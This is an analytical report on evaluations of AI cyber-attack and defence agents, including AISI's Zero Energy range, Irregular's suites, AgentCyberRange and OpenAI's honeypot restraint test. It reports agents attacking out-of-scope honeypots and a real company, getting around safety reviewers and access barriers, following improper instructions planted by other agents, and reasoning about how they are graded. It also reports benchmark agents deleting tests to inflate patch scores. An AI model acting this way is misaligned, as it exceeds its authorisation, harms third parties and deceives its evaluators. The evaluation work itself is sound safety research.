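AISI built its third range, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it, working with SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security architecture. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December with a technical report, Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, was built without a deliberately planted route to the objective. The NCSC's reviewers did not find a complete route, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which cites a summary by Madrobot.

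Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the range's network, which has three separate Active Directory forests, one each for corporate systems, management, and research and development. Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts, computers and permissions on a Windows network. A forest is a self-contained installation with its own administrators, so an attacker who controls one does not automatically control the others. Other protections include single sign-on, a workstation reserved for privileged administration, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines.

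The agent started on its own machine, connected to the network but without login credentials for the company's domains. AISI told it to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and gave it no hints. As proof, the agent had to recover the password hash of the domain's built-in administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one could be reused as a credential. Grading was as simple as in a capture-the-flag task, even though reaching the hash required a long attack.

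| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed runs | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | No successful run |
| Median cost | $168 | $429 | No successful run |

According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the attacks, and a router error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI intended.

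Luck is not a good explanation for results this consistent. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions were below 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding twelve times in a row. The equivalent figure for GPT-6 Astra's eleven successes is 76%. These calculations treat the runs as independent attempts in the same range, so they don't apply to other networks.

According to AISI's technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, the agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined findings from several systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that AISI considers the behaviour consistent with OpenAI's Critical rating for both models.

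AISI ran all the tests without internet access and monitored the agents' actions separately. CyberScoop reports that in July AISI had noticed agents in its research taking unsanctioned actions online. The agents' tool-building is more informative because they had to rely on what the models had learned in training and what they could find or create inside the range.

The runs cost little compared with a skilled intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. At that run's average price per token, the full budget of 100 million tokens for one run of The Last Ones would cost about $230. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. These figures use public prices for model access and exclude the cost of finding and preparing a real target.

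Engadget also reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but GPT-6 Astra, released in September, solved it. A test can therefore lose its value quickly. Both Astra models now succeed every time, so the success rate cannot show whether one is more capable than the other. They still differ in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was a little over a third of its predecessor's. But elapsed time is an imperfect measure of skill because it also depends on how quickly the computers running the model generate text.

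The next version of Zero Energy will strengthen the isolation between parts of the network. Mathur reports that AISI also plans to test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing the results would show whether an agent that fails from outside is unable to break in or unable to continue the attack once inside.

### What a range without a planted route can show

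If the evaluators at Tarn Freight removed the forgotten password and fixed the build server, the agent could reach the payroll record only by exploiting a weakness they did not know about. This would be closer to a real attack, because real targets do not deliberately leave a path for an intruder to find.

An agent's failure is harder to interpret when nobody has ever reached the range's objective, because the agent may have missed a route or there may be none. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy became more informative once the Astra models succeeded, which proved that the range was solvable as built. Sol's results still do not show how close it came to the objective.

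Evaluators also no longer have the ready-made list of steps. They can still define milestones, such as administrative control of a particular forest, but agents may take different routes and skip some of them. Evaluators have to reconstruct an agent's route from the logs to learn whether it defeated the defences as designed or benefited from a mistake in building them.

Despite these difficulties, success without a planted route is stronger evidence that an AI system can discover weaknesses. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, says that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks and that the results do not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. Help Net Security reports that Haigh considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the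 newest models could compromise some UK networks on their own. He bases this judgment on the range results and the NCSC's knowledge of how real organizations protect themselves.

### Irregular's three suites

Irregular applies the same principle to individual products. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges involving current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each has an objective that evaluators can verify, but no planted flaw or predefined solution. Depending on the challenge, the agent may have to find a new vulnerability or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration.

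Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on the same version of the suite.

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |
| *All challenges solved* | *34 of 226* | *86 of 226* |

The largest improvement was on the easy challenges, where the success rate more than quadrupled. The overall rise, from 15% to 38% of challenges, is a safer measure than the change in any one category, because the difficulty labels are Irregular's predictions and the results do not follow them closely. Sol did about equally well on easy, medium and hard challenges, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. The zero for elite challenges is ambiguous in the same way as a failure on an unsolved range, since some of the objectives may have no feasible solution.

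Because the targets are real products, success can have consequences outside the test. Astra found several unknown vulnerabilities that Sol had missed, including one that let Astra run its own code on the server of a widely used database system. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to the organizations responsible for the products. Astra also found a way to run code through a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines web pages. Under ordinary settings, an attacker would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

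Irregular concluded that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but OpenAI's own expert-led tests produced working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two evaluations may have used different targets and allowed different amounts of effort.

A second suite, CyScenarioBench, tests multi-stage attacks and is the closest of the three to a cyber range. It covers planning, adapting and recovering when an intermediate step fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol, and it succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 scenarios. If each scenario counts equally, Astra still failed about 34% of its attempts at those nine.

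The third suite consists of 22 short, self-contained tasks, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. Astra's average success rate was 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%, so these two categories can't show further improvement. In evasion, the skill of getting past security measures without being stopped, Astra scored 52%, about the same as Sol's 51%.

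Together, the three suites show more clearly than any one of them where Astra improved on Sol. Sol was already strong on most of the short tasks, but it was much weaker than Astra at finding flaws in real products and carrying out long operations. The short tasks alone would have shown only a modest difference between the two models.

### AgentCyberRange

AISI and Irregular do not publish their test environments in full, which limits what outsiders can check. Liu and colleagues built *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, which other researchers can download and run. Six security experts, each with more than five years of experience, helped build it. It divides an attack into two parts that evaluators score separately.

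The first part, breaking in from outside, has 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. Of these, 74 are genuine flaws, including 18 that were not public. The researchers added the other 36 and placed them behind ordinary application features, so the agent has to explore before it can attack.

The second part uses the eight internal networks and tests what happens after an intruder gets in. Agents must gain higher privileges, find useful information and move from machine to machine. Some machines restart periodically, so an agent must be able to regain access to those it has taken over. Others run antivirus software. The score counts machines compromised, much as AISI counts steps, so an agent earns credit even if it doesn't take over a whole network.

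Liu and colleagues tested six models. The table gives the share of targets each one solved at the lowest level of hints.

| Model | Web applications: average of three attempts | Web applications: best of three | Internal networks: average of three attempts | Internal networks: best of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 28.2% | 31.7% | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 26.4% | 15.0% | 22.0% |
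| Qwen-3.7-Max | 12.4% | 20.9% | 13.0% | 19.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8.2% | 18.2% | 12.2% | 19.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 19.5% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 3.0% | 8.2% | 5.7% | 12.2% |

GPT-5.5 led on both parts, but its advantage over Opus 4.7 was small on web applications and more than twofold on internal networks. Testing only web applications, the first stage, would have missed most of the difference. The Opus figure for internal networks excludes 12 attempts in which the model refused to continue.

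The ranking below GPT-5.5 is less certain. On a single attempt at the internal networks, Qwen-3.7-Max scored 19.5% and Opus 4.7 scored 12.2%, but Opus moved ahead over three attempts. Individual agents also varied a great deal between runs. GPT-5.5 failed to take over a particular machine with a standard tool in one run, but succeeded in another by writing its own attack program for the same weakness.

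The test conditions may have lowered some models' scores. GLM-5.1's attempts on the internal networks lasted 111 minutes on average, close to the two-hour limit, so its score may partly reflect speed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took more than seven times as long as this limit, which did not apply there. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.1 also ran in Claude Code, agent software that Anthropic made for its own models, because they had no equivalent of their own.

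GPT-5.5's success rate on web applications rose from 16.1% to 33.0% when the prompt identified the vulnerable pages and the type of flaw on each. On internal networks, the most detailed hints raised the rate from 31.7% to 46.3%. Exploration was therefore a large part of the difficulty, but GPT-5.5 still failed on more than half of the targets even with these hints.

The results on web applications support this explanation. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. The agents tended to stay on prominent pages and never reached the less obvious features where many of the flaws were, so they had no chance to exploit them.

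On the internal networks, agents wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness and failed to use what they had gained. In one scenario, agents took over a company's wiki but did not search it systematically for the login details that would have led to the next system, and they often got no further. A penetration tester would use the wiki to learn about the rest of the company.

Agents found some valid vulnerabilities that were not on the researchers' list, including a previously unknown one in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation program. The scoring software counts only listed vulnerabilities, which keeps the results comparable but understates what the agents found. FrontierCyber avoids this problem by checking whether the agent achieved the objective, whichever vulnerability it used.

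*AGENTCYBERRANGE* includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, which means that its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone can run it. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw access. In AISI's cyber tests, V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, but it cautioned that the shorter gap could not be used to predict whether open models would soon match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. By contrast, Help Net Security reports that Haigh, citing a lag of four to six months, expects open models to reach cyber capabilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

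Some of the ranges also gave a first indication of how attacking agents cope with defenses. When antivirus software removed a malicious file, agents could alter the file and quickly regain their position, so blocking known files was often not enough to stop them. But Liu and colleagues found that the agents repeatedly set off honeypots (traps that raise an alarm) and left warnings in the logs that could have exposed them to a defender who was watching.

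## Experiments that measure defence

A noisy attacker is easy to stop only if a defender notices the noise, works out what it means and responds without doing more damage than the intruder would. Evaluators usually divide this work into five tasks, each with its own scoring rule.

| Task | What the agent must do | Typical score | How an agent can score well without defending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find weaknesses | Report flaws before an intruder uses them | Real flaws reported, false reports | Report everything that looks suspicious |
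| Patch | Remove a flaw without breaking the software | A known attack now fails and ordinary tests still pass | Delete the tests, or copy a published fix |
| Detect | Pick out an intrusion from ordinary activity | Intrusions caught, harmless alerts dismissed | Call every alert an intrusion |
| Respond | Cut the intruder off | Correct and incorrect actions, time to containment | Disconnect every machine |
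| Recover | Remove the intruder's changes and restore services | Time until services work again | Restore a machine with its original flaw |

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) surveys 13 benchmarks and datasets, none of which fully limits what an agent can reach on the machine and over the network. An agent with command-line access may get a good patching score by finding the correct fix in the project's version history. In at least one benchmark, it could also edit or delete the tests used to score its work.

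The two error rates in detection mean little unless one knows how common real intrusions are. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent from Amazon Web Services on 794 cases based on past incidents. The agent caught 97.1% of the real intrusions and correctly dismissed 73.4% of the false alarms. If a company received 10,000 alerts and 100 of them were real, an agent with those rates would catch 97 intrusions and flag about 2,630 harmless alerts, or about 27 false alarms for each intrusion caught.

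The volume of events alone makes defence difficult. *BlueSTAR* (2026) points out that a live network produces hundreds of raw events per second, while an intruder's steps are spread over minutes. Its software groups events by the account behind them before passing them to a language model, which reduces the text the model must process and shows which account to act against.

An agent can identify the right intruder and still respond badly. *OpenSec* (2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. GPT-5.2 took at least one containment action in all 40 incidents and at least one wrong one in 33 (83%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted in only 25 incidents and took at least one wrong action in 18 of them (72%). Sonnet made errors in fewer incidents mostly because it acted less often. GPT-5.2 checked trusted evidence about the target before only about 38% of its containment actions.

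Tests of recovery often end once the agent has produced a plan. *SecRespond* (2026) has ten ranges in which the agent investigates a read-only copy of a compromised machine's disk and writes a repair plan. Evaluators score the plan against a list of checkpoints, but the agent can't carry it out, so the score doesn't show whether the machine's services would still work after the repair. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports a recovery time 23% shorter than that of other models, but lists more realistic figures for how long actions take among the improvements its evaluation still needs.

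### Attack/defence contests and the cost of downtime

In an attack/defence contest, each team receives an identical vulnerable machine and must protect its own while breaking into its opponent's. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports 23 such matches, each lasting 15 minutes, on the training platform Hack The Box. Each team ran two Claude Sonnet 4 agents at the same time, one attacking and one defending. The defending agent had administrator access to its team's machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of the opponent's machine.

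A team could earn up to 300 points for capturing flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available. Each match had two teams, so each role had 46 results.

| Result | Teams | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack: got into the opponent's machine | 13 of 46 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one flaw | 25 of 46 | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 of 46 | 23.9% |
| Defence: did both, and the opponent never got in | 7 of 46 | 15.2% |

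Defence did significantly better than attack (p = 0.019) when a single patch counted as success. When services also had to stay up, the advantage disappeared, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, but the sample is too small to establish that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first and third rows runs from a 22-point lead for attack to a 14-point lead for defence.

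The match-by-match results suggest that patching caused some of the downtime. Of the 25 teams that patched something, 14 lost availability points, compared with 7 of the 21 that patched nothing. The difference could be chance, and an opponent's attack can also interrupt a service. But it is consistent with the logs, where the researchers saw that defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the other 11 were won by capturing flags.

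Fifteen minutes also left little time for a multi-stage attack. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes 20-minute contests in which a model called alias1 played against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the attackers achieved little in those too. In the 23 matches, people sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the results don't measure fully autonomous play. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they used and urge defenders to adopt. Nobody can repeat the matches as they were, because Hack The Box closed the contest in June 2025.

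### Ranges with an AI on each side

No published range appears to have scored the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, as both attackers and defenders. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, however, AISI intends to simulate defended networks with monitoring software on individual machines and real-time responses to intrusions.

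*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest published test, which used an older model. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked several networks, first undefended and then protected by a defending agent. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on a company's own hardware.

In 60-minute sessions on two test networks without defenders, the attacker captured all 6 flags on the smaller network and 20 of 30 on the larger one. With a defender on one machine of the larger network, the attacker still captured between 18 and 21 flags. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network.

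These perfect scores greatly overstate how well the agents defended. On the larger network, the defenders had installed firewall rules that made every server unreachable. The researchers scored only the flags, so an agent received 100% even though it had shut the company down. The same run would have failed under the availability rule from the 2025 contests. The lower scores also overstate the defence, because they count every uncaptured flag as defended. One defender received 33% although the attacker took 20 of 30 flags, as many as with no defender.

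Two professional training ranges gave more informative results.

| Range | Defender | Machines taken over | First detection | Intruder contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | None | 11 of 13 in 4 h 11 min | – | – |
| Enterprise | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 in 12 h 9 min | About 2 hours | No |
| Enterprise | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 in 4 h 45 min | About 20 minutes | No |
| Military | None | 16, over about 48 hours in several sessions | – | – |
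| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 of 15 in 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes | Yes, 16 minutes later |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 of 15 in 4 h 39 min | Never | No |

In the enterprise range, the Opus defender changed the network's passwords but left default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker got into that system and found a new administrator password in its logs. The defender still slowed the attack to about a third of its undefended speed. The drop from 11 compromised machines to 6 is weaker evidence, because 11 was the higher count from two undefended sessions, and the other session also ended at 6, partly because some workstations crashed.

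The military range shows why a clean result doesn't prove that the defender caused it. The alias2-mini agent put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls, monitored the wrong part of the network and never detected the attacker. Existing strong passwords and limits on repeated logins stopped the attack. Those protections also helped the Opus defender. The undefended total of 16 machines exaggerates the contrast, since the attacker had taken only three after its first session of just over four hours.

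Each defended result comes from a single run. The defenders had a 30-minute head start, a description of the network and administrator passwords for it. The attacker was also easy to detect because it generated thousands of alerts, despite instructions to be stealthy. The results therefore probably exaggerate how well the defenders would detect a more careful intruder, as Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge.

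*ZERO-APT* (2026) makes the defender's position more realistic by showing the defending model only system logs, never the attacker's plans. Evaluators can set the defender to three strengths. The weakest setting has logs full of ordinary activity and no detection rules. The middle setting removes the ordinary activity and adds four rules. A better result at the middle setting therefore wouldn't show whether the rules or the cleaner logs had helped.

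### Whether a response comes in time

A defender who detects an intruder still has to act before the intruder reaches the objective. Suppose an attack on Tarn Freight, the invented haulage company, takes two hours. The agent spends 20 minutes mapping the network, 40 finding the password, 10 logging in to the build server, 40 gaining administrator rights and 10 reading the payroll record.

The defender notices the login to the build server as soon as it happens, 70 minutes into the attack, and needs 30 minutes to investigate and block the route to the database. The attacker still needs 50 minutes, so the defender wins.

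Now suppose a newer agent does every step in half the time. The defender notices the login just as promptly, but the attacker needs only 25 more minutes and gets the record five minutes before the block. The defender could win again by responding to an earlier sign of intrusion.

| What alerts the defender | Two-hour attack | One-hour attack |
|---|---|---|
| Login to the build server | Blocked at 100 minutes, record safe | Blocked at 65 minutes, record lost at 60 |
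| End of network mapping | Blocked at 50 minutes, record safe | Blocked at 40 minutes, record safe |

To stop an attack, the defender must respond in less time than the attacker still needs when the alert comes. A faster attacker leaves less time to respond, even if the defender performs as well as before.

Responding to earlier alerts can disrupt normal work. Tarn Freight's own technicians also scan the network, say ten times a month. If the defender blocks the database for an hour after each scan, the company loses ten hours of payroll service a month to false alarms. The average response time can be misleading here too. If half of the defender's responses take 5 minutes and half take 55, the average is still 30 minutes, but a defender that waits for the login fails to stop half of the two-hour attacks.

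In the enterprise range, the alias2-mini defender detected the attack quickly but did not respond usefully. It noticed suspicious connections after about 20 minutes, a sixth of the time Opus took. The attacker took another 84 minutes to obtain the passwords for the entire network, but the defender did not change them or secure the monitoring system in that time. Four hours in, the defender locked itself out by disabling its own login method.

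Other published attack times are hard to use as deadlines for defenders. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which four models typically first tried to exploit a flaw after about 30 seconds. The paper warns against treating this figure as universal, and a first exploit may be only the start of an attack chain. GPT-6.2 Astra's times on Zero Energy aren't deadlines either, because that range had no security team.

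### Simulators for training defenders

Researchers were training automated defenders before language models could defend networks. Their main method is reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error over many simulated attacks. Many train their agents in CybORG, a network simulator, and compare them in the CAGE challenges, a series of contests that use the simulator. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) describes the goal as removing attackers while keeping the network available to its users.

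A defender in CybORG chooses from a fixed menu of actions, such as analysing a machine, removing a malicious process, restoring the machine from a clean copy or setting up a decoy, whereas an agent in a range types commands. According to *Ask the Expert* (2026), the second challenge offers 145 possible actions. That paper uses a language model to advise a defender trained by reinforcement learning. In the 2025 paper, language-model agents and reinforcement-learning agents defended together in the fourth challenge, CAGE 4.

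CAGE 4 deducts points from a defender when users lose work, when they can't reach a service and when the attacker does damage. It also deducts one point for each order to restore a machine. A defender may therefore accept a short interruption to prevent a worse one, whereas the contests require full availability and would count any interruption as failure. However, the ranking of defenders in CAGE 4 depends on the size of each penalty.

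Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) audited this scoring in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, using the two defenders that other researchers treat as reference points, H-MARL Expert and KEEP. In paired tests, H-MARL Expert lost about 51 fewer points per simulated attack than KEEP. About 40 of those points came from the penalty for restoring machines, so most of H-MARL Expert's lead didn't reflect less harm to users or services. The tables in the challenge's documentation don't list this penalty. The simulator also ignores orders to an agent that is still busy with an earlier action, but it deducts points for the ignored restore orders anyway.

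Small differences in the rankings are unreliable as well. Identical copies of a defender, run against the same 100 simulated attacks, differed by up to 14.9 points because of random variation in their choices, while the gap between first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard was 4.65 points. When Rice and colleagues made the attacker concentrate on doing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points, so a good score against the standard attacker is weak evidence of performance against a different one. The researchers know of no defender trained this way that responds to attacks on a real company's network.

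### AISI's test on its own cloud platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of a research platform that AISI uses. Staff used several frontier models to look for security mistakes in a staging copy, which is a separate version of the platform for testing changes. The copy had the same defences as the live platform but no real data, and the work disrupted no users. The test assumed an attacker with an ordinary researcher's access who wanted to reach other people's data or login details.

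The staff tried three methods:

- A coding agent reviewed the platform's source code.
- An autonomous agent explored the running system and tried to reach information it should not have been able to read.
- A security researcher worked with a model, approved each action and followed up the best leads by hand.

The code review was the easiest to start and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it also took the most staff time. Many of the flaws were less serious than the reports indicated or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and others had protections elsewhere in the code that the model hadn't checked. Only experienced engineers who knew the platform could sort these from the real problems.

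The other two methods both found a mistake in how the platform separated its users. An ordinary user could combine five steps to reach other people's work and data without those people doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the entire project cost less than £1,000 in tokens. Neither figure includes the engineers' time.

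The exercise also tested the platform's monitoring. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions.

The flaws in this exercise were real, so finding them had immediate value, and AISI fixed them. But unlike in a range, nobody knows how many flaws there were, so the share the models found can't be calculated. AISI doesn't publish a score for each model or a count of false reports. The agents only played the attacker, and engineers did the checking and repairs, so the exercise doesn't show whether a model could have patched the platform or responded to an intruder by itself.

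### Whether skill at attack carries over to defence

Attack and defence probably differ somewhat, because an attacker can fail many times and still succeed by finding one route that works, whereas a defender has to cover every route. A careless fix can also do as much damage as an attack.

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested the same models on attack and defence. The attack tasks were 39 capture-the-flag challenges, each attempted three times. For defence, the models answered 31 questions about recorded intrusions by searching a fictional company's security logs.

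| Model | Attack challenges solved | Attack attempts refused | Defensive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 of 117 | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 of 117 | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 of 117 | 93.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 of 117 | 91.4% |

Sol's low attack score reflects its refusals, so it can't be compared with the other models' scores. Refusals don't explain why Opus ranked behind GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek on attack but ahead of both on defence. Even if Opus had solved every challenge it refused, its attack score would have been only about 80%, still below theirs.

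Raising the spending limit also helped less in defence than in attack. When Kassianik and colleagues raised DeepSeek's limit from $0.80 to $2.10 per attack challenge, its success rate rose from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling the limit on the defensive questions, from $2.10 to $4.20, added less than one point. The strongest defenders usually needed about 20 searches or other tool calls, so choosing the right searches seems to have mattered more than running many.

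The defensive scores are probably too high, because the questions have been public for years and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs. The ranking could be affected too, if some models had memorised more answers than others. The test also covers only investigation, so no model had to stop an intruder or keep a service running.

The case that skill at attack carries over to defence is strongest for finding flaws. On AISI's platform, the agents that attacked the running system gave clearer results than the one that only read the code. A working attack proves that the flaw is real, so skill at attack reduces the false reports that took up so much of the engineers' time. A defender can also run the attack first, with access to the source code and no need to hide. Digital Watch's *UK evaluates frontier AI for operational cybersecurity applications* describes similar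 work, a pilot in which UK government teams used frontier models to search public government code for weaknesses.

It is less clear how much being good at attack helps a model detect and respond to attacks. On the test networks, alias2-mini captured no flags as an attacker but matched Opus 4.6 as a defender. This is weak evidence that defence requires less skill, because on the larger network both models succeeded by cutting off every server. In the enterprise range, where such a shutdown didn't decide the result, Opus slowed the attacker considerably and alias2-mini barely slowed it.

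## Controlled experiments on staying within scope

The attack and defence experiments mostly measured skill. Two designs from 2026 measure both skill and restraint on the same tasks. OpenAI tested whether an agent with a legitimate task would attack something else when it got stuck. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Gray Swan AI tested whether agents would turn down jobs they should not accept.

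### OpenAI's honeypot test

In ExploitGym, the agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit it to retrieve a flag. OpenAI selected some of the hardest problems, including ones that may be impossible, and planted a second flag in the infrastructure around them. To get the second flag, the agent would have to break into one of two services that were not part of its task. One was an internal server for distributing software packages, where an ordinary user could exploit a weakness to gain administrator rights and steal the flag.

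The restriction was implicit, but OpenAI expects a well-aligned model to recognize that such services are off limits, no matter how often its legitimate attempts fail. OpenAI ran the test without its production cyber safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own behaviour.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs. OpenAI's launch announcement gives a lower figure of 48% for Sol, possibly because that figure isn't limited to maximum effort.

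OpenAI published results from a slightly updated version of the test on 22 September, this time separating attempted attacks from successful ones.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Solved the assigned problem legitimately | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Broke into the honeypot | 53.0% | 0% |
| Attacked the honeypot but didn't get in | 6.6% | 0% |
| None of these | About 40% | 98.7% |

Neither the solve rate nor the attack rate is enough alone. If OpenAI had accepted any captured flag, Sol would have scored about 53% and Astra 1.3%, making Sol look far more skilled. If it had published only legitimate solutions, the two models would have looked almost the same. A model that refused every problem would also have an attack rate of zero. Astra's few legitimate solutions show that it worked on at least some of the problems, but not how hard it tried in the other 98.7% of runs.

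GPT-5.6 Luna, another model in Sol's family, attacked the honeypot in 19.7% of runs and broke into it in 9.9%. Counting only break-ins would overstate Luna's restraint relative to Sol, which broke in more than five times as often but attacked only about three times as often. The rest of the gap in break-ins reflects skill, since about half of Luna's attacks succeeded, compared with almost nine in ten of Sol's.

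Inability doesn't explain why Astra made no attacks. In a separate experiment on monitoring, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a honeypot that stored files, and Astra broke in. This is close to the paired testing that would separate restraint from inability, but it covers only one kind of honeypot, and OpenAI used it to study how well monitors caught successful attacks, not how often attacks succeeded. The number of runs also limits what a result of zero can rule out. For example, zero attacks in 300 independent runs would still be compatible with a true attack rate of about 1%.

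### Whether Astra's restraint is general

OpenAI built the test after the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which its agents attacked a real company while working on hard ExploitGym problems. Training may have removed that visible failure without changing the disposition behind it. A model could score zero on the honeypot because it learned that attacking the infrastructure around a security test brings a penalty, and still be just as willing to break other rules when it gets stuck.

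On 9 September, six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI clarified that it had not built honeypot training environments to target this test or to reproduce the incident. It said it does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions when they arise in other training tasks, and it presents the honeypot as a test of whether the model also avoids them when it encounters an unfamiliar opportunity.

If this account is accurate, it rules out the simplest criticism, that OpenAI trained Astra on the test itself. Penalties on similar tasks could still have taught Astra to avoid this type of target in particular. OpenAI says it built two related tests, on blocked commands and access warnings, after Astra had finished training. For the honeypot test, it says only that development followed the incident.

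Results from OpenAI's other tests help in judging how far the improvement extends.

| Test | Behaviour counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | Attacking the planted services | 55.4% | 0% |
| Message board | Following improper instructions left by other agents | 52% | 0% |
| Blocked commands | Trying to get around a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Access warnings | Looking for another way past a barrier | 64% | 19% |
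| Replayed coding tasks | Serious misbehaviour flagged by a monitor | 0.135% | 0.063% |

The two largest drops to zero are in tests that OpenAI based on the incident. In tests with access warnings, Astra still worked around the barrier in almost a fifth of runs, and its rate of serious flags on coding tasks only halved. One would expect these results if training had mainly fixed the behaviour that made the news.

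But another possible explanation is better judgment overall, which would improve a model's behavior most in the clearest cases. Breaking into a server is plainly wrong, whereas the access warnings were mostly in low-stakes office tasks where an agent might reasonably misjudge what the user wanted. The drop to zero on blocked commands also fits this explanation, although Sol's rate there was already low.

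Results for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September, give firmer evidence about the honeypot test itself. GPT-6 Sol never attacked the honeypot either, but it handled access warnings only modestly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it carried out the improper instruction in 11% of the message-board runs in which it found the board. Whatever effect training had, a model's avoidance of the honeypot is therefore a poor predictor of how it treats other restrictions.

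### What the models' reasoning said about the test

OpenAI had another model check the agents' written reasoning for "metagaming", or reasoning about how a run will be graded, rewarded or monitored. Metagaming was much more common in the honeypot test than in replayed coding work. Astra's metagaming was mostly about whether the problem was intentionally impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot had been set up.

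An agent that thinks a problem is impossible may stop early, which gives it less time in which it might use the honeypot. It may also infer that the evaluators are testing whether it cheats. In either case it would leave the honeypot alone, but this would not show how it behaves when it expects to succeed and believes that nobody is checking. It was also reasonable for an agent to suspect that a problem was impossible, since OpenAI had deliberately chosen problems that might have no solution.

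A model that suspects a target is a honeypot may still attack it. Sol reasoned about how the honeypot was built and still attacked it in more than half of its runs, though it may not have attacked in the same runs where it expressed suspicion.

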